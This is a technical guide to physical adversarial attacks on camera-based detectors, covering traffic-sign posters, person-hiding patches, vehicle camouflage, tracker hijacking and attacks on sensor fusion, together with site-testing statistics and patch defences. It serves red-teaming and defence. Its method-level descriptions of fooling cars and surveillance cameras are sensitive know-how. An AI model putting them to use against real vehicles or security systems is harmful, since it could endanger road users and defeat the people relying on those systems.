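DiffSign uses an image generator to make a poster that a detector mistakes for a traffic sign but most people do not. Detectors rely heavily on a sign's shape and colour, while people rely more on its text, so the method can replace the text with a picture, such as a ghost or a robot. In a survey of 121 people, 21% took the DiffSign image for a real sign, compared with 90% for an ordinary sign.

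One of the two cars couldn't recognise stop signs, so the researchers mainly tested a 5 km/h speed limit sign, and also tested a "Children Crossing" warning on the other car. They placed the poster either in front of the car or to one side and drove past it ten times in each scenario. An experimenter in the back watched the displays and counted a success if the false sign appeared. Between runs, they moved the car away from the site and checked that its memory was clear. Otherwise, a sign stored on the first run could still be displayed during the second, so ten runs might produce only one independent result.

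| | Four-car hiding test | DiffSign test |
|---|---|---|
| Signs | Stop, 25 mph limit | 5 km/h limit, "Children Crossing" |
| Vehicles | Four models | Two models |
| Attacks | Three published methods | One new method |
| Runs | Three per combination, 90 in all | Ten per scenario |
| Speed | 5 mph | Not stated |
| Memory clearing | Recommends moving the car away between runs | Follows that recommendation |
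| Success rate | 6.67% | 97% |

The two results are compatible. Over five independent chances, a poster that works half the time gets into the memory 97% of the time, while a hiding patch with the same success rate keeps a sign out only 3% of the time. The decision rule alone could therefore produce a gap of this size between equally effective patterns.

DiffSign also seems to transfer better than older methods. In digital tests, its stop-sign poster fooled eight detectors 82.7% of the time on average, compared with 17.0% for the 2018 study's poster. The older poster fooled the detector it was designed for 98.6% of the time, but no other detector more than 20.4% of the time. Neither commercial test ran both hiding and appearing attacks with the same method on the same cars, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the decision rule rather than better transfer.

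The 97% figure also has weaknesses. The commercial test reports no control poster with the same shape and colours but no adversarial design, and a car might have read that as a sign too. There is some indirect evidence that it would not, since images made without the adversarial part of the method succeeded less than 1% of the time on YOLOv5. The test's speed is also unstated, which matters because a slow drive gives an appearing attack more chances to succeed and a hiding attack more chances to fail. Finally, a false sign on the dashboard does not establish that the car would brake or change speed.

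The paper also suggests that its stop-sign poster, which worked in only 47.8% of frames at night, could reach 100% at system level because of spatial memorization. At that per-frame rate, five independent chances would give a 96% probability of at least one success. The system-level rate could be much lower if the night-time failures cluster, with the detector missing the poster throughout some approaches.

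Tests on commercial cars go back at least to 2019, when Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues drove one production car around a track in the Negev desert at 30 to 70 km/h for *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*. They used printed signs to try to make the car read one speed limit as another. About 40% of the signs succeeded, and those worked on almost every lap, at different speeds and in changing light. This is more evidence that success depends on the particular pairing of pattern and car.

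The 40% success rate comes from a heavily selected set of designs. The team had first shown about 1,500 designs to another classifier on a television screen, then picked the most promising by score and by eye. They counted a test as a failure if the car didn't react to the sign, although that would be a success for an attack meant to hide the sign. They also counted it as a success when the recognition system froze for about a minute, which they hadn't expected.

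### How long a false object has to last

The rule for appearing attacks assumes that one successful chance is enough, but products differ in how long that chance has to last. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard for 125 milliseconds, and a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. A camera at 30 frames a second would capture about four frames in that time, too few to open a record under the six-detection setting that Jia and colleagues describe. The Tesla must have had a faster camera or needed fewer detections.

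In the simulations in *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), driving software repeatedly reported a false stop sign, but the car did not stop for one in any of the ten runs. A pedestrian stood at a junction wearing a T-shirt with a stop-sign pattern hidden in a picture of a red flower. The software, which describes the scene in words, reported a stop sign an average of 18.2 times per run, compared with 10.1 times for a plain T-shirt.

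The researchers then split the pattern between two pedestrians. When the pair walked along with the car, the car stopped in 5 runs out of 10. When they stood still, the car never stopped, even though the software reported more stop signs (25.8 per run, compared with 22.3). The total number of false readings therefore doesn't explain the stops. More plausibly, the walking pair stayed in view and made the car slow down repeatedly before it reached the junction.

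The adversarial pattern's contribution is less certain. With the same walking pair, an ordinary picture of the flower stopped the car in 3 runs out of 10, and plain T-shirts did so in 1. In samples this small, chance could easily produce the difference between 5 stops with the adversarial pattern and 3 with the ordinary picture.

A tracker can also make a short error last longer. Jia and colleagues designed an attack that removes the detector's box around a vehicle for a few frames and adds a similar box slightly to one side. The tracker matches the false box to the vehicle's record and calculates that the vehicle is moving sideways. After the attack ends, the record can continue on its false course for up to 2 seconds, and the real vehicle has no record until the detector has found it six more times. A parked car might then seem to pull out into the road, or a car ahead might seem to move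 out of the way.

The researchers tested this by altering 20 hand-picked video clips. Changing three consecutive frames worked nearly every time, whereas an attack that only hid the vehicle worked at most 25% of the time. They did not print a patch, so these figures measure the tracker's weakness, not the chance of exploiting it on a road. The attack still needed only two or three frames on average when the tracker was set to drop a track after 5 misses instead of 60. But at 30 frames a second, that setting would make the false track last about 0.17 seconds instead of 2.

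## Testing at a particular site

In the tests on commercial cars, the success of an attack depended so heavily on the combination of pattern and car that a deployer can't infer its own risk from somebody else's results and has to test the system it has installed. Staging encounters with printed patterns is slow, so the deployer should first use quicker tests to decide which encounters to stage.

| Stage | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
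|---|---|---|
| 1. Normal performance | How often the system fails when nobody attacks it | Anything about attacks |
| 2. Digital screening | Which patterns affect this detector in this site's pictures | That a print will work, or that the site is safe |
| 3. Simulation or a reconstructed scene | Where on the path a pattern probably works, including places too dangerous for a trial | Exact success rates, or the effect of anything the simulation omits |
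| 4. Physical trials on the installed system | The system-level success rate of particular prints in particular conditions | The rate for a better pattern or in other conditions |
| 5. An informed tester who adapts the attack | Whether someone who knows the system can beat it in a given time | That nobody could with more time |

### Attack gain

The first stage measures how often the system fails without an attack. The assessor later subtracts this rate from the failure rate under attack to get the attack gain. At the guarded yard, staff drive cars without adversarial patterns through the gate in every condition the later trials will cover, and count how many times a car triggers no alert.

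Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, give an example of how poor normal recognition could make an attack look effective. They digitally added patches to pictures of people and asked 11 models to draw a box around the person. On 999 street pictures taken from Waymo vehicles, InternVL3-2B, a small vision-language model, located only 27.6% of the people when there was no patch. With a plain grey square over the middle of each person, it located 305 people, slightly more than with no patch. The adversarial patch made it fail on 108 of those 305 people (35.4%).

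Suppose the model also kept missing the other 694. It would then fail on 802 of the 999 pictures, and an assessor who tested only with the patch would report an 80% success rate. But the model misses 72% of the people without an attack, so the attack gain is only 8 percentage points.

Subtraction can also understate a patch's strength. A patch can't hide a person the model has already missed, so the gain in this example couldn't exceed 28 points. Liang and colleagues therefore count only the pictures in which the model finds the person behind the grey square, which gives a failure rate of 35.4%. This conditional rate is a better guide to the patch's strength, though the raw failure rate better reflects how exposed the site is. The conditional rate is easy to calculate digitally, because the same picture can carry either the patch or the grey square, but no two drives through a gate are identical,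 so on site the assessor can only match runs approximately.

### Controls

Every trial needs three versions: no pattern, an ordinary pattern of the same size in the same place, and the adversarial pattern. The ordinary pattern measures how much of the effect comes from covering part of the object.

Covering a person can account for much of an adversarial patch's effect on a detector. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, digitally placed patches over people and measured average precision, a standard detector score that falls with missed and false detections. One detector scored 78.7 on clean pictures, 45.9 with a plain grey patch and 19.7 with the strongest adversarial patch, so covering the person accounted for 33 of the 59 points lost. For another detector, YOLOv2, it accounted for only 16 of 53 points.

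The same team then photographed people holding printed posters at 15 locations, with four photographs of each poster. Their controls were no poster, a white poster, a crop from a Seurat painting with similar colours, and their best adversarial pattern held upside down. The upside-down poster had the same ink, colours and contrast as the attack but worked poorly, which is good evidence that the detector was reacting to the arrangement of the pattern and not to any busy poster of that size. This control is easy to add, but it would be misleading for a pattern designed to work at every rotation.

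For an appearing attack, the ordinary pattern should be a poster with the same shape and main colours as the false sign.

### Screening patterns before printing them

In the second stage, the tester pastes candidate patterns into pictures that the site's own camera recorded during the first stage, because results can differ on pictures from elsewhere. Against the detector YOLO26s, the patch that Liang and colleagues designed succeeded in 65.3% of pictures similar to those used to design it, but in 38.7% of street pictures. Against YOLO11s, the success rate was higher on the street pictures, at 86.1% compared with 78.3%.

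The tester also has to score the results by the site's failure statement. When the patch attack succeeded against InternVL3-2B on the street pictures, the model usually still drew a box, but in the wrong place. Such boxes made up 29.5 of the 35.4 percentage points, while pictures with no box made up 4.6. A misplaced box may still trigger an alert at the yard, but it could mislead a system that uses the box to estimate how far away a person is. With the same patch, the attack's success rate against another model, Qwen3-VL-2B, rose from 20.1% to 95.6% when Liang and colleagues required the box to overlap the person's true position by 90% instead of 50%.

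Patterns that narrowly fail this screening should stay in the test, because in *AdvScene*'s physical check, pasted patches understated the real success rate at distances beyond 3 metres.

The third stage moves the surviving patterns along the path in a simulator or a reconstruction of the site. *AdvScene*'s version leaves out weather, motion blur, reflections, changes in light, and any radar or lidar. A simulation may also leave out physical effects that protect the system. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) attributes the weaker results of its attacks on a real robot partly to blur and clutter in the scene, and partly to the robot's smoothing of its movements, which made up for some bad decisions.

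### Cardboard celebrities and a screen

When printed patches are swapped by hand, their position shifts slightly, and a person holding them stands slightly differently each time. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* introduced a laboratory protocol in November 2025 that removes most of this variation. The researchers stood life-size cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities in a room with controlled light. A flat screen in front of each cut-out displayed one pattern after another at the same size, angle and position.

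They filmed from 2 to 9 metres away, at up to 45° to either side and 20° up or down. For each pattern, they averaged the detector's highest score from each frame. They used a black screen and a screen of random noise as controls. These proved necessary because the detector's scores for the cut-outs fell with distance even without an adversarial pattern.

This makes the protocol well suited to comparing patterns. It is less suited to predicting what will happen at a gate:

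- A screen gives out its own light and has no ink errors. The researchers even dropped the usual penalty for unprintable colours when they designed their patches.
- A cut-out is flat and still. From 45° it shrinks to 71% of its width, which a real person does not, and its clothes never crease.
- An average score doesn't show how often the system misses the person. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.5, as do two scores of 0.5. With a confidence threshold of 0.4, the system misses the person in half the frames in the first case and in none in the second.

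The researchers attributed the patches' erratic results at some distances to ambient light and losses in the imaging process. In later tests on real people, the patches only partly suppressed detection, and the poses did not match closely enough for a frame-by-frame comparison.

The researchers also tried the patches in physical tests on detectors other than the one they had designed them for, but considered the results not good enough to report. In digital tests, the same patches had cut one such detector's average precision from 100 to about 30. The unreported results would have been among the most useful to a deployer whose attacker doesn't know the model, because even a count of failures would have let the deployer put an upper limit on the attack's success rate.

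Wu, Lim and their team used a cheaper method, the "paper doll", which is a printed photograph of a person with a small paper patch laid on top. The dolls gave only slightly higher success rates than full-size posters, and the team concluded that most of the drop in success from digital to physical tests came from the camera's processing, pixelation and compression. A tester could therefore photograph paper dolls with the site's camera model before paying for large prints.

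### A car at one-eighteenth scale

Camouflage that covers a whole vehicle is expensive to test at full size. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed such a camouflage in a driving simulator, printed it on matte film and applied it to a factory-made 1:18 model car. They tested it from various angles and distances and in different surroundings. They counted an attack as successful if the detector's confidence in the car fell below 50%.

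| Detectors attacked | Success in simulation | Success on the scale model | Drop, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four used to design the camouflage | 76.81% | 65.71% | 11.10 |
| Convolutional networks | 82.08% | 72.76% | 9.32 |
| Vision transformers, a newer type of network | 79.99% | 70.63% | 9.36 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the simulated scenes not precisely matching the physical ones. The drop therefore combines the effect of real printing and photography with the effect of a different scene, so subtracting ten points from another simulation's result can't be relied on to give the physical rate. The study also counts a car that scores 0.4 as a successful attack, although a product with a threshold of 0.3 would still detect it. Its success rates don't isolate the effect of the attack, because they don't subtract detection failures on a plain model car.

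A scale model reproduces viewing angles well. A 4.5-metre car becomes 25 centimetres long, and from 1 metre away it fills as much of the picture as the real car would from 18 metres. But misplacing the film by 1 millimetre on the model is equivalent to an 18-millimetre error on the real car, and a print at 300 dots per inch has only as much detail across the car as a full-size print at about 17. The model in the trial also lacks a real car's speed, dirt and reflections from a curved windscreen. Full-size camouflage could work better or worse, so the result is good evidence that the attack still works when printed but weak evidence of how often it would succeed at a gate.

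### Trials on the installed system

The fourth stage is the first to test the site's camera, threshold, tracker and alert together. Each run is one complete encounter. It starts when the car enters the picture and ends when the alert reaches the guard or the time limit passes. The tester should close the area to other traffic and have a second person ready to stop the barrier by hand.

Testers should put the pattern on the object that the attacker would use. In the 2019 study, posters fooled FCOS more easily than any other detector tested, but FCOS was quite robust against the same kind of pattern on a shirt.

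The tester should randomize the order of runs with and without the pattern. If every run without the pattern takes place at noon and every run with it at four o'clock, the attack gain includes the effect of the change in light. The tester should also clear the tracker's memory between runs. If the guard's reaction is part of the system, the tester should not tell the guard which runs carry the pattern.

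### How many runs

If an attack fails in every run, its true success rate may still be well above zero. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, deal with the same problem in small medical trials where no patient suffers a side effect. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of no successes in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

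upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, with no successes | True success rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 149 | just under 2% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

In the commercial-car test, the 28 combinations of car, sign and pattern that failed had only three runs each, so each result on its own is compatible with an attack that works more than half the time. Testing against the guarded yard's 2% limit takes 149 runs without a success, or 236 if the plan allows for one success.

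The usual plus-or-minus formula doesn't work here, because for no successes in three runs it gives 0% plus or minus 0. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such intervals for tests of language models with fewer than a few hundred data points, and the same statistics apply to tests of cameras. The deployer should also fix the number of runs beforehand, because the 95% bound no longer holds if the tester keeps going until the result looks good.

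Attack gain is more uncertain than either failure rate because it depends on both. Suppose the system misses the car in 2 of 20 runs without a pattern and 6 of 20 runs with one, a gain of 20 percentage points. Even if the pattern had no effect, at least six of the eight misses would fall in the runs with the pattern about 12% of the time by chance.

### Why frames don't count as runs

The yard camera takes about 34 frames of each approaching car. If the detector finds a patched car in every frame of two approaches, the attack has failed in two trials, and the upper bound on its success rate is 78%. Counting the 68 frames as separate trials would wrongly put that bound under 5%.

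*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) estimates that k frames are equivalent to roughly k ÷ 2τ independent ones, where τ is the correlation time, the number of frames over which the resemblance between frames fades. With a correlation time of one second, or 10 frames, the 34 frames of one approach are equivalent to 1.7 independent frames. Even this is too high, because the formula assumes that the resemblance eventually disappears, whereas the print, the car and the weather stay the same throughout the approach.

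*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a similar case in language-model tests, where several questions refer to one passage of text. If the results within a group always agree, the group counts as a single observation. The safest rule on site is to count each run once, however many frames it contains. Runs on the same evening with the same print also share conditions, so the tester should spread the runs over several days and use more than one copy of the print.

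### An attacker who picks the moment

The bounds above describe an average over the conditions from which the tester sampled, but an attacker can choose when to attack. Suppose the 149 runs take place at random times of day and the attack never succeeds, so the deployer can claim a success rate under 2%. Two percent of a day is 29 minutes, so the attack could still work every time for almost half an hour each evening, when low sun shines into the lens. An attacker who has watched the gate for a week might know about that half-hour.

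The tester should first look for the worst conditions, using the earlier stages and a few physical runs in each kind of light and weather, and then carry out the full number of runs in the worst ones, all of them new. If the tester picks the worst of twenty conditions after three runs in each, those three runs probably make the condition look worse than it is, because it was selected partly by chance.

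If a run takes three minutes, a tester can do ten in a half-hour at dusk, so 149 runs take 15 evenings. A deployer that doesn't have that much time can do fewer runs and report the higher bound that results.

### Letting an informed tester adapt

In the fifth stage, the tester acts as an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. The deployer gives the tester the threshold, the tracking rule, any defence against patches and the results of the earlier runs, as well as the model if the attacker profile allows it. The tester can then change the pattern, place or time of the attack and try again. Such changes can matter a great deal, as they did in simulation when researchers redesigned stop-sign attacks around a car's braking and tracking.

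*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares 11 defences and includes adaptive attacks, but leaves patterns printed on clothes or cars to future work. For most defences, the deployer will therefore have to commission its own tests against physical adaptive attacks.

A success at this stage proves that a working attack exists, and the tester can then use new runs to measure how often it works. A failure is harder to interpret because it depends on the tester's skill and time. Two weeks without a success don't establish an upper bound on what someone else could do, so the tester should report how long they had and what they knew.

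### Reporting the result

The entries below are invented, for the guarded yard.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System tested | Camera, lens, firmware and detector version; threshold 0.5; alert after three detections |
| Failure | Unauthorised car follows another through the north gate and no alert reaches the guard within 5 seconds |
| Conditions covered | Dry weather at dusk, 5 to 50 lux, car at 10 to 18 km/h, over 15 evenings |
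| Attacks tried | 40 patterns digitally, six in print, the best one in the main trial; also a tarpaulin over the bonnet |
| Tester's knowledge | Model parameters, threshold and tracking rule; two weeks to adapt, with results after every run |
| System-level success rate | 1 of 149 runs (0.7%), with a 95% upper bound of 3.1% |
| Controls | No failures in 60 runs without a pattern, or in 60 with a grey card of equal size (upper bound 4.9% for each) |
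| Untested conditions | Rain, fog, snow, infrared mode, two patched cars together |
| Changes that require a new test | New camera, lens, firmware, model, threshold, tracking rule or lighting; a moved camera or lane; a published attack on this detector |

The system in this example has not met its 2% limit because, although the observed rate is 0.7%, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.1%. The deployer can improve the system or plan a larger trial, but can't discard the one success as a fluke.

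The last row also covers small changes. Some newer systems find objects in response to a written request, and an installer might reword that request without thinking of it as a change to the system. When Liang and colleagues reworded the request to one such model, MiniCPM-V 4.6, the success rate of the same patch rose from 9.2% to 42.7%.

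## Changing the conditions a deployer controls

A deployer whose system fails to meet its limit, as the guarded yard's did, can change the site, the equipment or the way staff use the output. How much of this the deployer controls depends on the industry. A car park operator can move a camera in an afternoon, while a company that runs automated taxis usually has to leave the cameras where the carmaker put them.

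| Condition | Surveillance | Driving | Industry | When it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | Site operator | Carmaker | Plant or machine builder | Installation; for a car, only at purchase |
| Lighting | Site operator, near the camera | Carmaker (headlights), road authority (street lamps) | Plant | Installation, operation |
| Access to the scene | Site operator, on its own land | Road authority, in theory | Plant | Installation, operation |
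| Lens protection | Site operator | Carmaker; the owner inspects and cleans | Plant | Installation, operation |
| Model choice | Vendor; operator chooses the product | Carmaker | Vendor or machine builder | Purchase |
| Secrecy of model and settings | Vendor and operator | Carmaker | Vendor and plant | Purchase, operation |
| Thresholds and tracking rules | Installer, if the product allows it | Carmaker | Plant engineers, if the product allows it | Installation, operation |
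| Extra sensors | Site operator | Carmaker | Plant | Purchase, installation |
| Human review | Site operator | Driver or fleet operator | Plant | Operation |
| Updates | Vendor issues, operator installs | Carmaker | Vendor issues, plant schedules | Operation, under terms set at purchase |
| Weather | Nobody | Nobody | Plant, if indoors | Only by limiting when the system runs |
| Sunlight | Nobody, though a hood reduces glare | Nobody | Plant, with blinds | Installation, for a hood or blinds; otherwise as for weather |
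| Public behaviour | Nobody | Nobody | Few members of the public | Not at all |
| Objects others place in view | Operator can remove them afterwards | Road authority can remove them afterwards | Plant | Operation |

At an outdoor site, the deployer has little control over the last four conditions. It can fit a hood against glare and take down a poster once someone notices it. Otherwise, it can only rely on the system less, for instance by posting a guard at the gate in fog. The best time to negotiate the other conditions is when buying the system, because a deployer that has already signed may find that the vendor has locked the confidence threshold.

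### Moving, lighting and guarding the camera

Moving a camera can put the critical part of the path outside a patch's operational envelope. At the yard, the patch works at viewing angles below 45°, and the camera views a car waiting at the barrier at about 35°. If the operator moves the post 2.5 metres towards the barrier, the angle rises to about 50° and the detector finds the car. The move takes a few hours, worsens the view of number plates and requires a new site test. An attacker who notices it can tilt the patch or design one for steeper angles, since attacks in the 2018 stop-sign study hid signs at 60°. Moving the camera helps most against someone who has copied a pattern and can't redesign it.

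A steady lamp keeps the camera out of night mode and leaves an attacker fewer dark hours to wait for. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports a physical trial in which attacks weakened as the light increased over five levels. But the trial used a phone camera, and brighter light can also give a security camera a sharper picture of the patch, so the operator should test with the lamp on. An attacker can break the lamp, though that leaves evidence.

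Fences and patrols stop people from putting up adversarial posters, but not from wearing an adversarial pattern or driving in with one. Access control therefore helps a factory line more than a gate that strangers approach all day. It also protects the lens from tampering. For a fixed camera, software can compare the empty scene with a stored image every hour, which should reveal tape on the lens or a shifted mount sooner than a weekly inspection would.

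### Thresholds, secrecy and updates

Lowering the confidence threshold recovers real objects whose scores a patch has pushed down, but it also lets in ordinary mistakes. Wu, Guo and colleagues (*AdROD*, 2026) found both real objects and mistakes among the detections that scored below 0.5 in their stop-sign tests, and no single threshold separated the two. An attacker who learns the new threshold can try to push scores below it, and one who wants to create false objects benefits immediately.

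Keeping the model secret forces an attacker to rely on transfer from other models, which failed against most of the commercial cars. Secrecy protects less if the product displays its scores. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports suppressing detections in 77.5% of cases using the scores alone. Its method tailors a patch to each image, and a printed patch can't change from one image to the next, so the figure overstates the danger at a gate. Still, hiding the scores and restricting who can submit test pictures takes little effort, though neither step stops someone who buys the same camera and experiments at home.

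Deployers can harden a detector by updating it with training on known patches. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) reports repeated rounds of this training with the detector YOLOv10, with new patches designed against each hardened version. Later versions resisted attack better than earlier ones, but new patches designed against them still reduced performance below its level with a plain grey patch. An update therefore gives only temporary protection, and it requires a new site test.

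### When a second sensor gives independent evidence

Suppose a patch makes one camera miss 40 cars in 100 runs, with one car per run. If a second camera also misses 40% of cars, independently of the first, both would miss about 16 of the 100 cars. But if both cameras run the same detector and see the patch, the second might miss 36 of the 40 cars that the first missed. A deployer therefore needs to measure how often the second sensor fails in the runs where the first has failed, because the second sensor's overall failure rate doesn't reveal this overlap.

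A second camera facing the back of the car is unaffected by a patch on the front, but the attacker can put another patch on the back. Using a different detector in one camera forces the attacker to find a pattern that works on both. A sensor that measures something other than appearance is harder to fool with a printed pattern. For example, a wire loop under the lane responds to the metal in a car and can count two cars when the barrier opened for one. The attacker's best response is probably to drive so close to the car in front that the loop registers one long vehicle, so testers should try this.

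Thermal cameras offer partial protection. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) reports that attacks that change only visible texture fail in infrared, so a thermal camera provides good independent evidence against an ordinary print. However, an attacker who knows about the camera can choose a pattern that affects both visible and infrared images. *MEC-Patch* (Huang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 56.5% against systems that combine the two, in simulated scenes that included snow, desert and a city at night. A random patch succeeded in at most 1.4% of cases. The paper doesn't report a trial with a manufactured patch, so the result establishes a shared weakness but not how often someone could exploit it at a gate.

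Researchers have also fooled lidar and cameras together, although carmakers combine the two partly on the assumption that an attacker can't. Chen, Liu and Li (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, designed an object that both sensors missed, with a success rate above 90%, and confirmed the effect with a 3D-printed version. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes an object that also deceives radar. In November 2026, Li, Du and colleagues reported in *Agent-OBJ* that an object shaped like a pedestrian could evade both a camera detector and a combined camera-lidar detector. They inserted it digitally into recorded driving scenes and needed only the detectors' output scores to design it.

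An attacker can sometimes ignore the second sensor. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) presents an attack on camera-lidar systems that targets only the camera. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026), Zhou, Wu and colleagues suggest why radar may not help either. They tampered with one sensor at a time in five camera-radar systems. In one of these, CRN, heavy blur on the camera image lowered the detection score by about 25%, while deleting 70% of the radar points lowered it by about 3%.

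That makes CRN look robust to radar attacks, but only because it makes little use of the radar. Such systems commonly propose objects from the camera image and then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. If the camera misses a car, the software may discard the radar's evidence of it. Zhou and colleagues didn't test patches, but the design has the same weakness against them. A buyer should ask whether the second sensor can raise an alert on its own. If it can, hiding an object becomes harder, but the system produces false alarms from both sensors.

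### Software that removes patches

Most patch defences look for a suspicious area in the picture and blank it out or blur it before the detector runs. For years, each new defence came with its own tests, which made comparison difficult. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, published in August 2025, compared 11 defences on the same tests. The researchers made 94 patches using 13 attack methods against 11 detectors, then pasted them onto people in two public image collections, producing 94,000 images. Nine of the defences are empirical, meaning that only test results support them. The table gives the average precision for detecting people, where higher is better. Without a defence, it averaged 30.7.

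| Defence | Average | Worst pairing of attack and detector | When the attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | More affected than DIFFender |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | Largely unaffected |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 | Weakened |
| LGS | 71.6 | 29.6 | Easily bypassed with a smoother patch |
| Adyolo | 63.1 | 26.6 | Weakened |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 | Easily bypassed |
| Jedi | 58.9 | 19.0 | Relatively robust |
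| Zmask | 56.7 | 6.4 | Relatively robust |
| DIFFender | 56.2 | 12.0 | Less affected, because it works partly at random |

The top three are nearly tied on average, so their other properties matter more to a buyer. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, too slow for live video, while NutNet takes 71 milliseconds. NutNet was only average at locating patches, but it restored the detection of people better than NAPGuard, which was the best at locating them. A vendor's figure for the share of patches its product finds therefore doesn't show how well the product restores detection.

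According to its researchers, PAD resists adaptive attacks because its large, complex model makes it hard to calculate how to improve the patch. But a more patient attacker may get around that, for example by approximating the calculation.

Patches that look like natural pictures, such as a dog, got past most of the defences. Against patches from one such method, SAC barely changed the score, and PAD raised it from 73.5 to 83.2. But these patches were weak attacks to begin with, so the defences had less of the score to recover. Training on more varied patches raised the scores of existing defences by an average of 15 points.

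For the physical trial, the researchers printed 30 of the patches and took 540 frames with an iPhone 16 Pro, at 3, 6 and 9 metres, in five levels of light and at angles up to 90° to either side. Attacks weakened with distance, and detection scores rose from about 60 at 3 metres to 85 at 9 metres. Defences did worst within 30° of straight on, where scores were 30 to 50% lower than at other angles. Defences that did well in digital tests generally did well here too, except PAD, which often mistook people for patches and removed them. The trial provides limited evidence because it has only 18 frames per patch, barely one for each combination of distance and light even before accounting for angle, and the patches were not adapted to the defences.

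Whether the attacker adapts to the defence matters a great deal. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (April 2026), Zhang, Chang and colleagues attacked every defence with full knowledge of how it worked. With no defence, a patch held by a person cut the score of Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, to 37.0. NAPGuard raised it only to 47.0, and LGS lowered it further, to 24.8. In the 2025 comparison, where the attacker hadn't adapted, the same type of detector scored 85.8 with NAPGuard and 80.6 with LGS.

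Their own defence, ASD, separates the picture into fine and coarse detail and blurs any area with unusually strong contrast. An attacker can avoid the blurring by using a faint pattern, so the researchers paired ASD with a detector whose developers had hardened it by training it on faint attacks. The attacker must then choose between a strong pattern that ASD blurs and a faint one that the detector resists. The table gives the scores on the hardened detector, again under adaptive attacks.

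| Added defence | Held patch | Patch on a T-shirt | Pattern covering the clothes | Camouflage clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 | 9.6 | 29.1 | 39.6 |
| NAPGuard | 82.1 | 36.8 | 27.6 | 41.3 |
| ASD | 88.0 | 62.0 | 70.1 | 54.6 |

Without a patch, the detector with ASD scored 96.1, so even this defence loses many detections when an informed attacker covers the whole garment. It takes 57 milliseconds per image, compared with 23 for the detector alone. In videos of real people wearing clothes designed against an undefended detector, ASD on the hardened detector scored 100. That is excellent protection against someone who copies a published pattern, but the test included no clothes designed to beat ASD. Zhang and colleagues did not test NutNet or PAD, so it isn't clear which defence is best overall.

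*AdROD*, published in August 2026, generates slightly different detectors at random for each frame and combines their results, so the attacker can't know which model to design for. On a private road, a printed patch fooled the undefended detector in every frame between 8 and 4 metres from a stop sign. With ten random detectors running all the time, the attack's average frame-level success rate over the approach was 2.5%. In a third party's test, with another camera on a vehicle at 20 km/h, the success rate fell only from 75.9% to 31.0%. In digital tests, an adaptive attacker did slightly better than an ordinary one, with a success rate of 25.7% compared with 19.5%.

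Running ten detectors continuously takes 13 times as much computing. An on-demand mode uses less by starting the extra detectors only when a tracked object suddenly disappears. Waiting for one, three or five missed frames gave attack success rates of 3.3%, 5.8% and 7.9%. Ordinary misses kept triggering the defence when it waited for only one frame, so Wu, Guo and colleagues chose three. In their driving simulation at 40 km/h, the vehicle never missed a stop in the continuous mode but occasionally did in the on-demand mode, because the sign appeared in too few frames for the software to track it reliably.

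Certified defences offer a mathematical guarantee, rather than test results, against patches within stated limits. One, PatchCleanser, covers different parts of the picture with pairs of masks. If the model gives the right label under every pair, a patch small enough to fit under one mask can't change the final answer. This works badly on traffic signs, because a mask can hide the digits that distinguish a 30 from an 80. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026), training a model on masked signs raised the share of images with a guarantee from 4.8% to 60.0%.

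That guarantee covers one square patch of up to 2.4% of the image. If a 60-centimetre sign fills the picture, the patch can be up to about 9 centimetres wide, and the guarantee doesn't cover a larger sticker. The remaining 40% of images have no guarantee, though they aren't necessarily vulnerable. The defence also requires up to 666 runs of the model per image, and accuracy on clean signs falls from 99.2% for an ordinary model to 93.7%.

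### What false alarms cost

A patch defence can also warn staff of an attempted attack. At 10 frames a second, a camera takes 864,000 frames a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 864 false alarms. If a guard needs 20 seconds to check each one, that is 4.8 hours of work a day for a single camera. Published detectors often have higher false-alarm rates. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) gives 2% as an example target rate, which would mean 17,280 false alarms a day for the same camera.

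The usual remedy is to require several flagged frames in a row. The table assumes that a patch is in view for 14 frames, as at the yard, and that the alarm flags each frame independently with the probability shown.

| Flagged frames needed | False alarms, if independent | False alarms, in bursts of 30 frames | Attack caught, 80% of frames flagged | Attack caught, 30% of frames flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
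| One | 864 a day | 864 a day, from 29 events | Over 99.9% | 99% |
| Three in a row | One in about three years | 29 a day | 99% | 22% |
| Ten in a row | Practically none | 29 a day | 19% | Under 0.01% |

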